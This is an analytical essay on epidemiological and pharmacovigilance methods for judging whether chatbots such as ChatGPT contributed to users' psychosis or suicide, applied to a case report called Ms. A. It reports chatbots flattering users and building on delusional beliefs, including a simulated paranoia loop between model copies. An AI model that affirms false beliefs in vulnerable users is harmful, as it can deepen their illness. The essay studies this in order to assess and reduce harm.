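OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Suppose that nearly all of them use ChatGPT, that it has no effect on suicide, and that they die by suicide at the world's average rate. That rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, according to World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a statement from the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Then

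1,200,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 ≈ 107,000 deaths a year, or about 2,050 a week

Even if ChatGPT were harmless, about 2,050 of the people who used it in any given week would die by suicide the following week. The true number could be much higher or lower, because users differ from the world's population in age, sex and country.

A person's use of a chatbot shortly before their death is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed. If half the teenagers in a country talk to a chatbot every week, about half of those who die by suicide will have talked to one in their last week, even if chatbots contributed to none of the deaths.

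But the calculation doesn't show that ChatGPT contributed to none of these deaths. Suppose 20 people a week died who would have lived without it. The total would rise by 1 per cent, and nobody would notice, because chance alone typically moves a weekly total of this size by about 45 in either direction (the square root of 2,050). If ChatGPT also prevented 40 suicides a week, the total would be 20 lower than without it, even though it had contributed to 20 deaths.

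The table below shows OpenAI's estimates of the share of users who show signs of crisis, from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column applies these estimates to the 2026 user count, which assumes that the shares haven't changed since.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | Out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
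| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. OpenAI also warns that its detection system has to allow some false alarms to catch enough real cases. False alarms matter a great deal when the signs are this rare. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 per cent in the first row.

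Any group this large includes many people in crisis, so these shares are not estimates of harm. They do help with a common type of case, in which someone dies after writing to a chatbot about suicide. On these figures, nearly 900 users a week show signs of suicidal planning for every user we would expect to die even if the chatbot had no effect. Such messages are good evidence that a person was in danger, but they don't show that the chatbot caused the danger. The chatbot's replies are much more informative about that.

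### From a relative risk to a probability

To get from a base rate to a judgement about one person, an assessor needs the relative risk, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among comparable people without the exposure. Say that a large study finds 6 new cases of psychosis a year per 10,000 heavy chatbot users and 2 per 10,000 among similar people who don't use chatbots. The relative risk (RR) is 3. Two of the six users would have fallen ill anyway, so the chance that any one of the six would have escaped without the chatbot is four in six. This is the probability of causation, and the usual formula for it is

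(RR − 1) / RR = (3 − 1) / 3 ≈ 67%

A relative risk of 2 gives exactly 50 per cent. Some American courts have therefore treated a doubling of risk as the point at which causation becomes more likely than not. The best-known example is a 1995 appeal in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, over whether the morning sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. The court held that plaintiffs who relied on statistics had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk, but that a weaker link could be enough alongside other evidence about the individual.

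If courts treat the rule as a strict cut-off, every claim against a product that raises a risk by 90 per cent will fail, even though the product accounts for nearly half of the cases among its users. The formula also assumes that the comparison was fair. If people who are already becoming ill turn to chatbots, heavy users will have a high relative risk even if chatbots have no effect.

### Why the formula gives only a minimum

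Even when the comparison is fair, the formula can understate the true figure, as the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins proved in the late 1980s.

People who were exposed and fell ill within a year form three groups. Without the exposure, the first group would have stayed well all year, the second would have fallen ill later in the year, and the third would have fallen ill at the same time. The formula subtracts everyone who would have fallen ill by the end of the year anyway, so it counts only the first group. It leaves out the second group, even though the exposure made them ill sooner.

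Suppose 100 heavy users become psychotic in a year. Without the chatbot, 80 of them would still have become psychotic that year, but 30 of those 80 would have stayed healthy for six months longer. The relative risk is 100/80, or 1.25, and the formula gives 20 per cent. But the chatbot caused or hastened the illness in 50 of the 100. A study that counts cases at the end of the year can't identify the 30 whose illness came sooner, because they are ill by then either way. Whether their cases pass the but-for test depends on how strictly the assessor reads the words "as it did", and most people would consider losing six months of health a real harm.

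The formula also gives too low a figure if the exposure protects some people while harming others. If a chatbot makes 10 people ill and prevents illness in 10 others, the total number of ill people doesn't change and the formula gives zero.

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, who study the mathematics of causation, worked out in 2000 how far off the formula can be. They considered whether the harm would have happened at all, and left aside whether it would have come later. Call the risk among exposed people *p*₁ and the risk among comparable unexposed people *p*₀. If the two groups really are comparable, the probability of causation (PC) lies between these limits:

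max(0, (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, (1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁)

The lower limit on the probability of causation is the extra risk divided by the exposed people's risk, or (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. The upper limit is the share of people who stay well without the exposure divided by the exposed people's risk, capped at 100 per cent. When the harm is rare, this ratio is far greater than 1, so the upper limit is 100 per cent. In the example with 6 and 2 cases per 10,000, the probability of causation is between 67 and 100 per cent. With a relative risk of 1.1, it is between 9 and 100 per cent.

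The formula is exact only if the exposure never prevents the harm. Likewise, if a safer version of the chatbot might also have harmed some women who would otherwise have been safe, four in ten is the minimum share it would have spared among women like the one who told the chatbot of her despair.

Tian and Pearl also derived limits for groups that are not comparable. These combine ordinary records of who used the product and who fell ill with an experiment showing what would happen if nobody used it:

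[P(ill) − P(ill if nobody is exposed)] / P(exposed and ill) ≤ PC

PC ≤ [P(well if nobody is exposed) − P(unexposed and well)] / P(exposed and ill)

As before, anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1.

Imagine 10,000 people, half of them heavy chatbot users. In a year, 30 of the heavy users and 10 of the others become psychotic, so the relative risk is 3 and the simple formula gives 67 per cent. Suppose an experiment also shows that 25 of the 10,000 would have become psychotic if nobody had used chatbots heavily. The lower limit is then (40 − 25)/30, or 50 per cent. It is lower than 67 per cent because the heavy users were at greater risk to begin with. Even without heavy use, 15 of them would have become psychotic, compared with 10 of the others. The upper limit is again 100 per cent.

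### Updating the odds with the facts of the case

A relative risk describes a group, but an assessor usually also knows details about the person. Bayesian methods for drug reactions combine the two kinds of evidence. The assessor bases the starting odds on what happens to similar patients. They then update those odds as in the methotrexate example, but with a separate likelihood ratio for each finding.

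odds after = odds before × ratio for timing × ratio for dechallenge × …

Naranjo and other researchers developed a version for drug reactions in the 1980s, with separate ratios for the patient's history, the timing, the features of the reaction, dechallenge and rechallenge. Few assessors use the method by hand, but software has made it practical. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian network that experts defined and that the drug safety centre in Porto uses routinely. The network maps how the facts of a case affect one another's probabilities. According to Algarvio and colleagues, two of whom work at the centre, it cut assessment time from days to hours and mostly agreed with expert judgement. This is useful, but a network that agrees with experts will also repeat their mistakes.

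This example uses invented numbers to show how the method might work for a chatbot. After two months of talking to a chatbot for several hours a night, a 24-year-old man with no psychiatric history becomes convinced that someone has hidden a transmitter in his flat.

| Finding | Chance if the chatbot contributed | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log shows that the chatbot mentioned a transmitter before he did | 40% | 5% | 8 |
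| His first strange messages came after the nightly use began | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| A new night job cut his sleep that month | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| He recovered in hospital on an antipsychotic, without the chatbot | 70% | 70% | 1 |

The ratios multiply to 8 × 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 8, so the facts of the case make the odds that the chatbot contributed eight times as high as before. The recovery doesn't change the odds because the drug would explain it whether or not the chatbot contributed.

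The assessor still needs the starting odds, which can be calculated from the relative risk (RR) if the simple formula holds. The chance that the chatbot contributed is then (RR − 1)/RR and the chance that it didn't is 1/RR, so the odds are RR − 1.

| Relative risk for similar people | Starting odds | Odds after the four findings | Chance that the chatbot contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 7% |
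| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 89% |

Each row starts with ten times the odds of the row above. For the same man and the same chat log, the result changes from very unlikely to nearly even to very likely, and nobody knows which row is right. An assessor who reports one of these percentages without the starting odds hides the assumption that matters most.

The ratios also need to allow for overlap between findings. If the log shows that the chatbot brought up the transmitter first, his messages about it were bound to come after he started using the chatbot. The second finding then partly repeats the first, so its ratio should be closer to 1 than to 2. With a ratio of 1, the middle row drops from 44 to 29 per cent. Evidence can also be counted twice because of how cases reach an assessor. A family that found a disturbing log may report the case for that reason, while families that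 found nothing stay silent. If the starting odds come from reported cases, they already reflect the disturbing log, and the assessor should not count it again at full strength.

### What studies had found by late 2026

To find the right row, researchers need a study that compares people who use chatbots with similar people who don't. No such study of psychosis, mania or suicide appears to have been published by late 2026. Researchers have mostly counted harmed users instead.

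In the largest count of psychosis linked to chatbots, Bergson and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013 per cent) whose psychosis a chatbot had reportedly worsened. The true share may be much higher, because a patient could be counted only if a clinician had learned about the chatbot and written it down. The figure also does not give a relative risk, since nobody knows how many of the other patients used chatbots.

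Bergson and colleagues suggest that their figure agrees with OpenAI's 0.07 per cent, but the resemblance means little because their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of all users in a single week.

Of the study's 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That period makes up about 57 per cent of the study period, so about 16 cases would have fallen in it if they were spread evenly. The model's flattery could explain the excess, but many more people were also using chatbots by then, and clinicians had begun to hear about the problem and ask patients about it.

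A similar search in Denmark found 38 patients, with a median age of 28, whose psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 described possible harm from chatbots. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, list delusions, suicidal behaviour, eating disorders and mania among the problems, and note that the Danish researchers did not systematically measure how much the patients had used chatbots. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots heavily, which then makes them worse. A count of patients can't show whether this explanation is correct.

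There is even less evidence on mania alone. Seven of Bergson's 28 patients had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, and the Danish search found some manic patients, but neither study compared these patients with people who didn't use chatbots.

Reviews can make the evidence look larger than it is. Abesadze and colleagues refer to 35 clinical cases, but the entries in their table include an expert opinion article, a survey of 1,004 students and a review of news stories, alongside single patients such as Ms. A. The total is therefore not a count of independent patients.

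Randomized trials exist for loneliness and dependence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships, though the chatbot group reported a stronger desire for social contact after one and two weeks. Participants kept to their tasks on about 6.6 days out of 7, so the lack of effect isn't because people stopped using the chatbot. But ten minutes a day is far less than the people in the case reports used chatbots.

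A larger trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), randomly assigned 981 people to a text or voice chatbot and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) report in *Technological folie à deux* that a subset of the most isolated participants accounted for such results in this trial and a related study. Although the trial was randomized, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so it is no better than a survey for showing whether heavy use causes loneliness. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

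Survey results are mixed. In the student survey that Abesadze and colleagues summarise, chatbot users were more likely to have moderate to severe depression. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, found less loneliness among people who used AI for company, but more among the users who depended on it emotionally. Both surveys questioned people only once, so they can't show whether the AI use came before the differences in depression or loneliness. Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment in which people gave up AI assistants, which is better evidence of an effect on loneliness, but the effect was small.

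None of this work could have detected a rise in psychosis. Internationally, an average of about 27 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, we would expect 0.02 cases among 981 people followed for four weeks, or about one case if researchers ran the trial 50 times. The next table shows how many people a study would need in each group, users and non-users, for an 80% chance of detecting a given relative risk within a year.

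| True relative risk of psychosis | Lowest probability of causation | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 29,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 87,000 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 6.1 million |

For suicide, which is rarer, detecting a doubling would take about 264,000 people in each group. National health registers could reach that size if they recorded chatbot use, which they generally don't. Only the companies have records of use by millions of people, but they lack the medical histories.

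Experiments on mechanisms can make general causation more plausible without measuring a rate. Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot, in 300 conversations of ten turns each. Paranoia on either side increased it on the other. But the researchers had told the chatbot which personality to adopt, sometimes a paranoid one, and simulated users are poor stand-ins for real people. The experiment supports the idea that such a loop can occur, and leaves open how often it makes anyone ill. (Three of the researchers work for Microsoft or Google DeepMind, which make chatbots.)

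### What news reports can and cannot add

Most people learn about harm from chatbots through the news. The review of media accounts by Chung and colleagues is the most systematic look at this coverage, and it shows that the coverage is of little use to an assessor. They screened the first 100 Google News results for each of several searches and kept 71 articles in English or French, published between September 2025 and January 2026.

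Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned other possible explanations for the harm, and more than half gave no information about the person's psychiatric history. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 fully coded articles. A few lines from a log can be badly misleading, as the Ms. A case shows. Chung and colleagues did not rate the articles' credibility or check them against medical or court records, because they were studying the coverage.

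The figures are also easy to misread because they count articles, which are labelled "cases" in the abstract. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of 61 articles, but the full set of 71 articles covers only 36 cases, so a death reported in ten articles counts ten times. The same problem affects the finding that 19 of 21 reports about minors involved a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. Repeated coverage of a few lawsuits over teenagers' deaths could produce most of that difference, and 42 of the 45 articles with information on legal action mentioned a lawsuit.

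We can learn almost nothing about how common the harm is from the number of reported cases. Dohnány and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million at an earlier stage of its growth. At the world's average suicide rate, about 21,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide in the four months the articles span. Journalists reported on a few dozen cases at most, so they must have chosen them for some reason besides the person's use of a chatbot, often probably a disturbing log or a lawsuit. Cases selected this way can't be used to estimate a rate, but the selection doesn't weaken the evidence within any one of them.

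Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain why counts from AI incident databases have the same weakness. Reports can rise because a system has become more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because journalists have become more interested. They could separate these causes for self-driving cars because California makes companies report their collisions and the miles they drive. For chatbots, the equivalent would be compulsory reports of serious harm and figures for hours of use, broken down by age and version.

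### A vaccine procedure that asks about earlier evidence first

WHO has a procedure for judging suspected vaccine reactions that makes population evidence an explicit step. It matters here because vaccines have the coincidence problem too. Health services give them to millions of healthy infants, some of whom will fall ill that week for unrelated reasons. After confirming the diagnosis and which vaccine the person received, the assessor asks, in order:

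1. Is there strong evidence that something else caused the event? If so, the case is "inconsistent" with a causal link, meaning coincidental.
2. Does earlier research show that this vaccine, or a mistake or anxiety in giving it, can cause such an event, and did the event fall within the period of raised risk? If both are true, the case is "consistent" with a causal link.
3. Is there strong evidence against a link? If so, the case is "inconsistent".
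4. If none of these settles it, what do the remaining facts suggest, including how often the event happens without the vaccine?

A case that reaches the fourth question is often classified as "indeterminate". WHO uses part of that category for cases where the timing fits but no one has yet shown that the vaccine can cause that kind of event.

The second question helps keep a safe vaccine from being blamed for coincidences, but it also makes harm from a new vaccine harder to recognize in the first people affected. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, went on sale in the United States in 1998. In earlier trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others had developed a dangerous folding of the bowel called intussusception. The relative risk was about 2.3, but with so few cases the difference could easily have been due to chance. Reports of more cases led health officials to suspend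 use of the vaccine in July 1999, larger studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Under today's procedure, reviewers would probably have classified a case from late 1998 as "indeterminate" at the time, but a year later they would have classified the same case, with the same medical notes, as "consistent".

Jacob Puliyel and Pathik Naik object that, under the scheme, a reaction too rare to show up in the trials before licensing can never count as caused by the vaccine when it first appears, however many cases follow. WHO's answer is to pool the indeterminate cases and look for a pattern, which is how the problem with RotaShield was found. This works only if someone keeps records of the cases and doesn't treat "indeterminate" as "probably not caused by the vaccine".

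Early chatbot cases are in the same position as the infant's case in 1998, and may stay there longer. The answer to the second question is no, or not yet, and the studies that could change it need at least tens of thousands of people. Meanwhile, a company could point out that no case has ever been graded "consistent", even though the reason is that nobody has done the research. The Naranjo scale also counts earlier reports, but a case without them misses only one point.

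The first question could also lead an assessor to treat a vulnerability as a competing cause. Ms. A had lost a great deal of sleep and was taking a stimulant. An assessor might call that strong evidence of another cause and stop there, although the chatbot could have acted together with both. Puliyel and Naik give a similar example of a child with a heart defect who develops a fever and heart failure after a vaccine injection. They say that the scheme would not count the vaccine as a cause because the defect was also involved.

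An assessor can record two judgements separately: how strongly the facts of the case suggest that the chatbot contributed to the harm, and what researchers knew at the time of the assessment about whether chatbots can cause this kind of harm. When a large study appears, someone can update the second judgement for every old case without reopening the chat logs.

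## Turning the evidence into a grade

Ms. A's doctors had her medical history, her chat logs and a relapse to compare with her first psychotic episode. Most people who assess a chatbot case will have less evidence, so hers is a fair test of the drug safety scales. The harm to grade is the first episode, and the relapse is evidence about it.

### Ms. A on the Naranjo scale

The ten questions are short, and some answers depend on how strictly an assessor reads the question. LiverTox, a reference work on drug-related liver injury from the US National Institutes of Health, includes instructions that rule out some answers and leave others open. The table shows the lowest and highest scores an assessor could reasonably defend for each question.

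| Question | Low | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier conclusive reports | 0 | +1 | Detailed reports now exist, but an assessor may find them inconclusive |
| 2. Harm came after exposure | +2 | +2 | She became convinced during a night of talking to ChatGPT |
| 3. Improvement on stopping | 0 | 0 | An antipsychotic could explain her recovery |
| 4. Return on re-exposure | 0 | +2 | The psychosis returned after she went back to ChatGPT, but other things had changed too |
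| 5. Other possible causes | −1 | 0 | Lost sleep and a stimulant may have been enough, or may only have made her vulnerable |
| 6. Return on placebo | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |
| 7. Toxic level | 0 | 0 | Nobody knows what a toxic amount of conversation would be |
| 8. Worse at a higher dose | 0 | 0 | Her use and her symptoms grew over the same night, so either could have driven the other |
| 9. Similar reaction in the past | 0 | 0 | She had not used a chatbot before |
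| 10. Objective confirmation | 0 | +1 | Psychiatrists observed the episode, but no test can confirm a delusion |
| Total | 1 | 6 | |
| Grade | Possible | Probable | |

The answer to question 1 depends on when the case is assessed. An assessor may answer yes if at least two published reports describe the reaction in detail. When Pierre and colleagues wrote up the case, the only earlier report they knew of in the psychiatric literature was the bromide poisoning, where a chemical caused the psychosis. Several others have appeared since, so an assessor can now give the same case a point that wasn't available in 2025.

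For question 4, the harm must return unequivocally after the patient restarts the drug at a similar dose and by the same route. A generous assessor would count Ms. A's relapse, but a strict one would not, because so much else had changed.

The best available answer to question 5 is "not known". Answering "no" earns 2 points, but it requires a systematic and complete search that has ruled out other causes, and the case report mentions no drug screen or brain scan. LiverTox's instructions exclude factors that merely make someone susceptible, so an assessor who puts the lost sleep and the stimulant in that category can avoid losing a point. Pierre and colleagues call these factors "contributing or confounding", which supports treating them either as sources of susceptibility or as alternative causes.

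Under the instructions for question 10, direct observation by a qualified person counts as objective evidence, so 1 point is the better answer. But the wording on the form is only "objective evidence", so someone used to laboratory results might give 0.

Re-exposure accounts for 2 of the 5 points between the two totals, and it matters most to the grade. Without those 2 points, the highest possible total is 4, which is still "possible". With them, an assessor also needs two of the other three disputed points to reach "probable". The relapse scores 0 under the rule suggested earlier for confounded results, so "possible" is the better-supported grade.

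The method of Naranjo and colleagues requires a separate score for the stimulant, methylphenidate. It fairly clearly gets 1 point on question 1, because its prescribing information warns of psychosis. If the other questions are answered as they were for the chatbot, the stimulant scores between 2 and 6. Its lowest possible score is therefore higher than the chatbot's, and its highest is the same. LiverTox adds that assessors should consider whether two suspects acted together. That may well have happened here, but the form has no points for it.

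A more serious problem is that the chat logs, the best evidence in the case, hardly affect the score. Suppose ChatGPT had spent the whole night telling Ms. A that her brother was gone and that she should go to bed. If she had still fallen ill and had the same relapse three months later, every answer in the table could stay the same.

### Ms. A in the WHO-UMC categories

The WHO-UMC system also gives "possible", but the result is clearer. The timing is reasonable, but other causes could explain the episode and the effect of stopping is unclear. *Adverse Reaction Reporting*, from New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe, has a version of the same categories in which either problem is enough for "possible".

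"Possible" is close to the default grade for a confirmed illness that came after the exposure and has another plausible cause. *Herpetic anterior uveitis following COVID-19 vaccines* reports nine patients whose eyes became inflamed after vaccination. All nine scored 2 on the Naranjo scale, with 2 points for timing, 1 for objective confirmation and minus 1 for another possible cause. An assessor who accepted the psychiatrists' observations as objective confirmation, and otherwise chose the lower-scoring answers, would also give Ms. A 2 points. Neither scale gives any weight to what Pierre and colleagues found in her chat logs.

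### The highest grade a death can reach

If the person has died, no one can answer the questions about stopping, re-exposure and placebo, and the question about blood levels doesn't apply to a conversation. These four questions account for up to 5 of the scale's 13 points.

| Questions that count | Highest total with no competing cause | Highest total with a competing cause |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 13 | 10 |
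| Without stopping, re-exposure, placebo and blood level | 8 | 5 |
| Also without dose and earlier reaction | 6 | 3 |

A death linked to a chatbot can score no higher than 8, so it can't reach "definite", which starts at 9. This is true even if the complete log shows the chatbot urging a healthy person towards an act that kills them, and the person writes that they are doing it only because the chatbot said so.

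The totals of 8 and 5 are optimistic because they include a point for symptoms that worsened as use increased and another for a similar reaction to a chatbot in the past. Few records would support both points, and a strict assessor would refuse the first because a death has no degrees of severity. The bottom row shows a more realistic case, in which a person died after a long depression that could explain the death by itself. That case would score at most 3.

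A drug death can score slightly higher, up to 9, because a toxic level in the blood after death adds 1 point. LiverTox's instructions also let an assessor answer yes to the re-exposure question without any re-exposure if the drug is already well known to cause the reaction and giving it again would be unethical. That would raise the maximum score for a death to 10, or to 7 with a competing cause. No one could honestly use this exception for chatbots and suicide today. If large studies one day established the link, old cases could move up to "definite" even though nobody had learned anything new about the people who died.

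The WHO-UMC criteria, read literally, are even stricter. Both "certain" and "probable" require a reasonable response to withdrawal of the drug, so no death could be graded above "possible".

Few drug cases reach the top grade either. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, examined 1,676 reactions that pharmacists had scored at a children's hospital in Kansas City. Only 25 (1.5 per cent) were graded "definite". The pharmacists answered "unknown" to the re-exposure question in 88 per cent of cases, and to the questions about placebo, blood level and dose even more often. But 96 per cent of the reactions had eased when the child stopped the drug or received an antidote, and that evidence is never available after a death. If a company says that no death has ever been graded "definite", the absence of such grades reflects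 how the form adds up points.

### How other fields changed the method

Assessors of devices, talking therapies and physical treatments have had the same trouble with questions written for drugs. Most kept the questions about timing and competing causes, and loosened or dropped the rest.

The European guidance on device trials, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Safety reporting in clinical investigations of medical devices* (2020), still considers what happens when use is stopped and restarted, but only where this is clinically feasible. It also covers harm that reaches the patient through someone's decision. If a diagnostic device gives a false result and the patient has an unnecessary treatment, or misses an effective one, the harm can count as related to the device. A chatbot case involves the same chain from output to belief to act. Mistakes in using the device also count towards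 a causal relationship, so a manufacturer can't clear its product by saying the user misunderstood it.

Assessors of device trials judge the device and the surrounding procedure separately, and may find that both contributed to the harm. In a chatbot case, assessors could similarly separate what the model wrote from what the rest of the product did, such as sending notifications at midnight.

When the records in a device trial are too thin for anyone to assess a case, the sponsor must classify it as "possible" and report it. The same case would count as "doubtful" on the Naranjo scale. An event is exempt from reporting only if the sponsor and the investigator both grade it "not related". The device rule makes sense for reporting, because a sponsor could otherwise avoid a report by not investigating. The drawback is that "possible" can mean either that the evidence was balanced or that it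 was missing.

Psychotherapy is the most useful comparison because the exposure, as with an AI system, is mainly conversation. In 2013 the German psychiatrist Michael Linden published a checklist for unwanted effects of therapy, based partly on research into drugs. *Evaluating the UE‐ATR Checklist* (Houben, Backus and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The therapist first marks which of 16 kinds of unwanted event, such as new symptoms or a longer course of treatment, have happened. For each one, the therapist then chooses the context in which it developed, rates its relation to the treatment on five levels from "unrelated" to "related", and rates its severity on a separate five-level scale.

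Linden's checklist differs from the drug scales in two useful ways. The therapist notes an event before judging what caused it, so events of doubtful origin are still recorded. The therapist also has to say what about the therapy might have done the harm, by choosing one of eight contexts. These include the choice of focus, the patient's loss of inhibition and the relationship with the therapist. A version for chatbots might include agreeing with a false belief, discouraging contact with other people and claiming to be conscious.

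It is less clear whether the checklist improves judgement. Houben and colleagues gave 104 psychology students and clinicians an invented case about a police officer whose therapy had stalled. His therapist had arrived late, and one session had left him distressed. The researchers gave the checklist to 59 participants, chosen at random. Everyone then divided 100 points of responsibility among the therapist, the method, the patient, the disorder and other circumstances.

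The researchers measured how far each person concentrated the points on one cause, using an index on which 1 means that a single cause received them all. The average was 0.362 with the checklist and 0.363 without it. Both groups gave the therapist about 34 points. Even so, 34 of the 59 people who had the checklist rated its effectiveness positively. The test was not demanding, since six of the 59 hadn't used the checklist and the other group was already fairly balanced. The result is still a warning to anyone designing a new form, because users may like one that doesn't change their conclusions.

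Researchers who borrow the checklist often trim it. In *Walk-and-talk versus conventional psychotherapy for men with depressive symptoms*, a trial protocol, psychologists filled in a version after every session but recorded only events they thought were related or probably related to the therapy. This leaves out the doubtful cases, and the psychologists deciding which to leave out are judging their own work. *Metacognitive training in the acute psychiatric care setting*, a study of hospital patients, kept the rating of how events related to treatment but dropped context and severity, and took its information from the ward staff's notes.

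Trials of physical treatments can also use where on the body the harm appears as evidence. Hong, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture*, reviewed a treatment that leaves surgical thread under the skin. The thread is hard to withdraw, so the reviewers considered withdrawal only "when applicable" and judged local reactions mainly by whether they appeared at the treatment site. In a chatbot case, the nearest equivalent to a treatment site is the subject of the conversation, but it is a much weaker clue because people talk to chatbots about what already troubles them.

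Digital studies have sometimes kept very little of the original method. In *Remote Monitoring for Rheumatoid Arthritis Flare During Drug Tapering*, Sarvestan, Shahmandi and colleagues (2026) plan to follow about 100 patients with wrist sensors and weekly questionnaires. Their six grades depend on timing and other explanations, but not on what happens when a patient stops or restarts using the device, although a wristband is easy to take off. The title of their table still refers to "trial medication". Their scale includes a grade for cases that nobody can assess, which the device guidance lacks.

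### An illustrative scale with separate judgements

None of these versions makes full use of a transcript, the one kind of evidence that chatbot cases have and drug cases don't. The scale below is an illustration that nobody has validated. It makes the transcript central and separates three things that a single grade tends to mix: how certain it is that the system contributed, how much it contributed, and how good the record is.

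Before grading, the assessor writes a one-sentence question that names the harm, the outputs and the alternative they are compared with, such as "Compared with replies that declined to discuss her brother's return, did GPT-4o's replies that night help to bring on her psychosis?" A case may need several such questions, each with its own grade.

The assessor then grades certainty.

| Certainty | Criteria |
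|---|---|
| Strongly supported | A log or equally direct record shows the outputs, and they came before the harm. Something specific ties them to what the person believed or did. The assessor has checked every row of the list of competing causes and found none that could explain the harm by itself. Good evidence shows that the alternative would have prevented or reduced the harm. |
| Probable | A log or equally direct record shows the outputs, and they came before the harm. The assessor has checked the main competing causes, and thinks it more likely than not that the alternative would have prevented or reduced the harm. |
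| Possible | The outputs came before the harm, or may have, and could have contributed. But another cause could explain the harm about as well, or a link between output and harm rests on assumption. |
| Unlikely | The harm was already complete before the outputs, or the outputs have no apparent bearing on it, or another cause explains it so well that the alternative would probably have changed nothing. |
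| Unassessable | The assessor cannot establish what the person received or whether it came before the harm, or the accounts contradict each other, and nobody can obtain better evidence. |

If better evidence may still arrive, the assessor writes "pending" and says what is missing. The separate judgement about general causation, suggested earlier, goes in a dated note.

The top grade does not require re-exposure, so a death can receive it. Drug safety specialists already accept some single cases without re-exposure when the match between product and injury is specific enough. They might still object that this makes the grade too easy to reach, since re-exposure is among their best evidence. But the grade also requires good evidence about what would have happened otherwise, which should keep it rare, especially for suicide, where what the person would otherwise have done is usually the hardest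 thing to establish.

For the second judgement, the assessor assumes that the system contributed. They choose its role from the six described earlier, which range from starting the harm to failing to intervene. Then they estimate how much it contributed.

| Size | What the alternative would have changed, if the system contributed |
|---|---|
| Decisive | The person would have escaped this kind of harm |
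| Substantial | The harm would have been clearly milder, later or shorter |
| Slight | The difference would have mattered little to the person |
| Not known | The evidence does not allow an estimate |

A man who may have had a stroke because of a chatbot's advice would be graded "possible, decisive", and a woman whose chatbot almost certainly made one bad night a little worse would be graded "strongly supported, slight". If the assessor reported only certainty, her case would look more serious. The drug scores have the same limitation. Murali and colleagues found almost no correlation between a reaction's Naranjo score and its severity (0.03, where 1 would be perfect).

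The last judgement concerns the record.

| Completeness | What the assessor has |
|---|---|
| Full | The whole log with times, the version and its instructions, medical records, and an answer for every competing cause on the list |
| Partial | The log for the period that matters, with a list of what is missing |
| Thin | Excerpts, or only what the person or the family remembers |
| None | No usable account of what the system produced |

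Completeness shows how far a new document could move the grade. In the invented rash case, a question that nobody asked raised the Naranjo grade, but in this scheme it would appear as a gap in the record. The bromide patient's case would be "possible, decisive, thin", because the evidence for the chatbot's part in it is his own memory. If someone recovered the log and found ChatGPT recommending bromide as a seasoning to a man who had never heard of it, the certainty could rise by two grades.

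### Ms. A on the adapted scale

Ms. A's case needs at least three sentences. In each, the comparison is with replies that gave her ideas about her brother no support.

| Claim | Certainty | Role and size | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's replies helped to bring on the first episode | Possible | Starting; size not known | Partial |
| GPT-4o's replies strengthened and shaped her belief about her brother | Probable | Shaping and worsening; substantial | Partial |
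| GPT-5's replies helped to bring on the second episode | Unassessable | Not known | Thin |

As on the drug scales, the first claim stays at "possible" because lost sleep and a stimulant could explain a psychotic episode that week about as well as the chatbot could. If the chatbot did contribute, it might have brought the illness on a few days early or caused an episode she would not otherwise have had, and nothing in the record helps to tell which.

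The second claim gets a higher grade because the transcript is directly relevant to it. ChatGPT built on the hope she brought to the conversation, and she grew more convinced as the night went on. Sleeplessness explains her openness to such an idea much better than it explains the idea's details. An assessor who thinks her self-described tendency to magical thinking would have led her to the same certainty without ChatGPT could reasonably choose "possible" instead.

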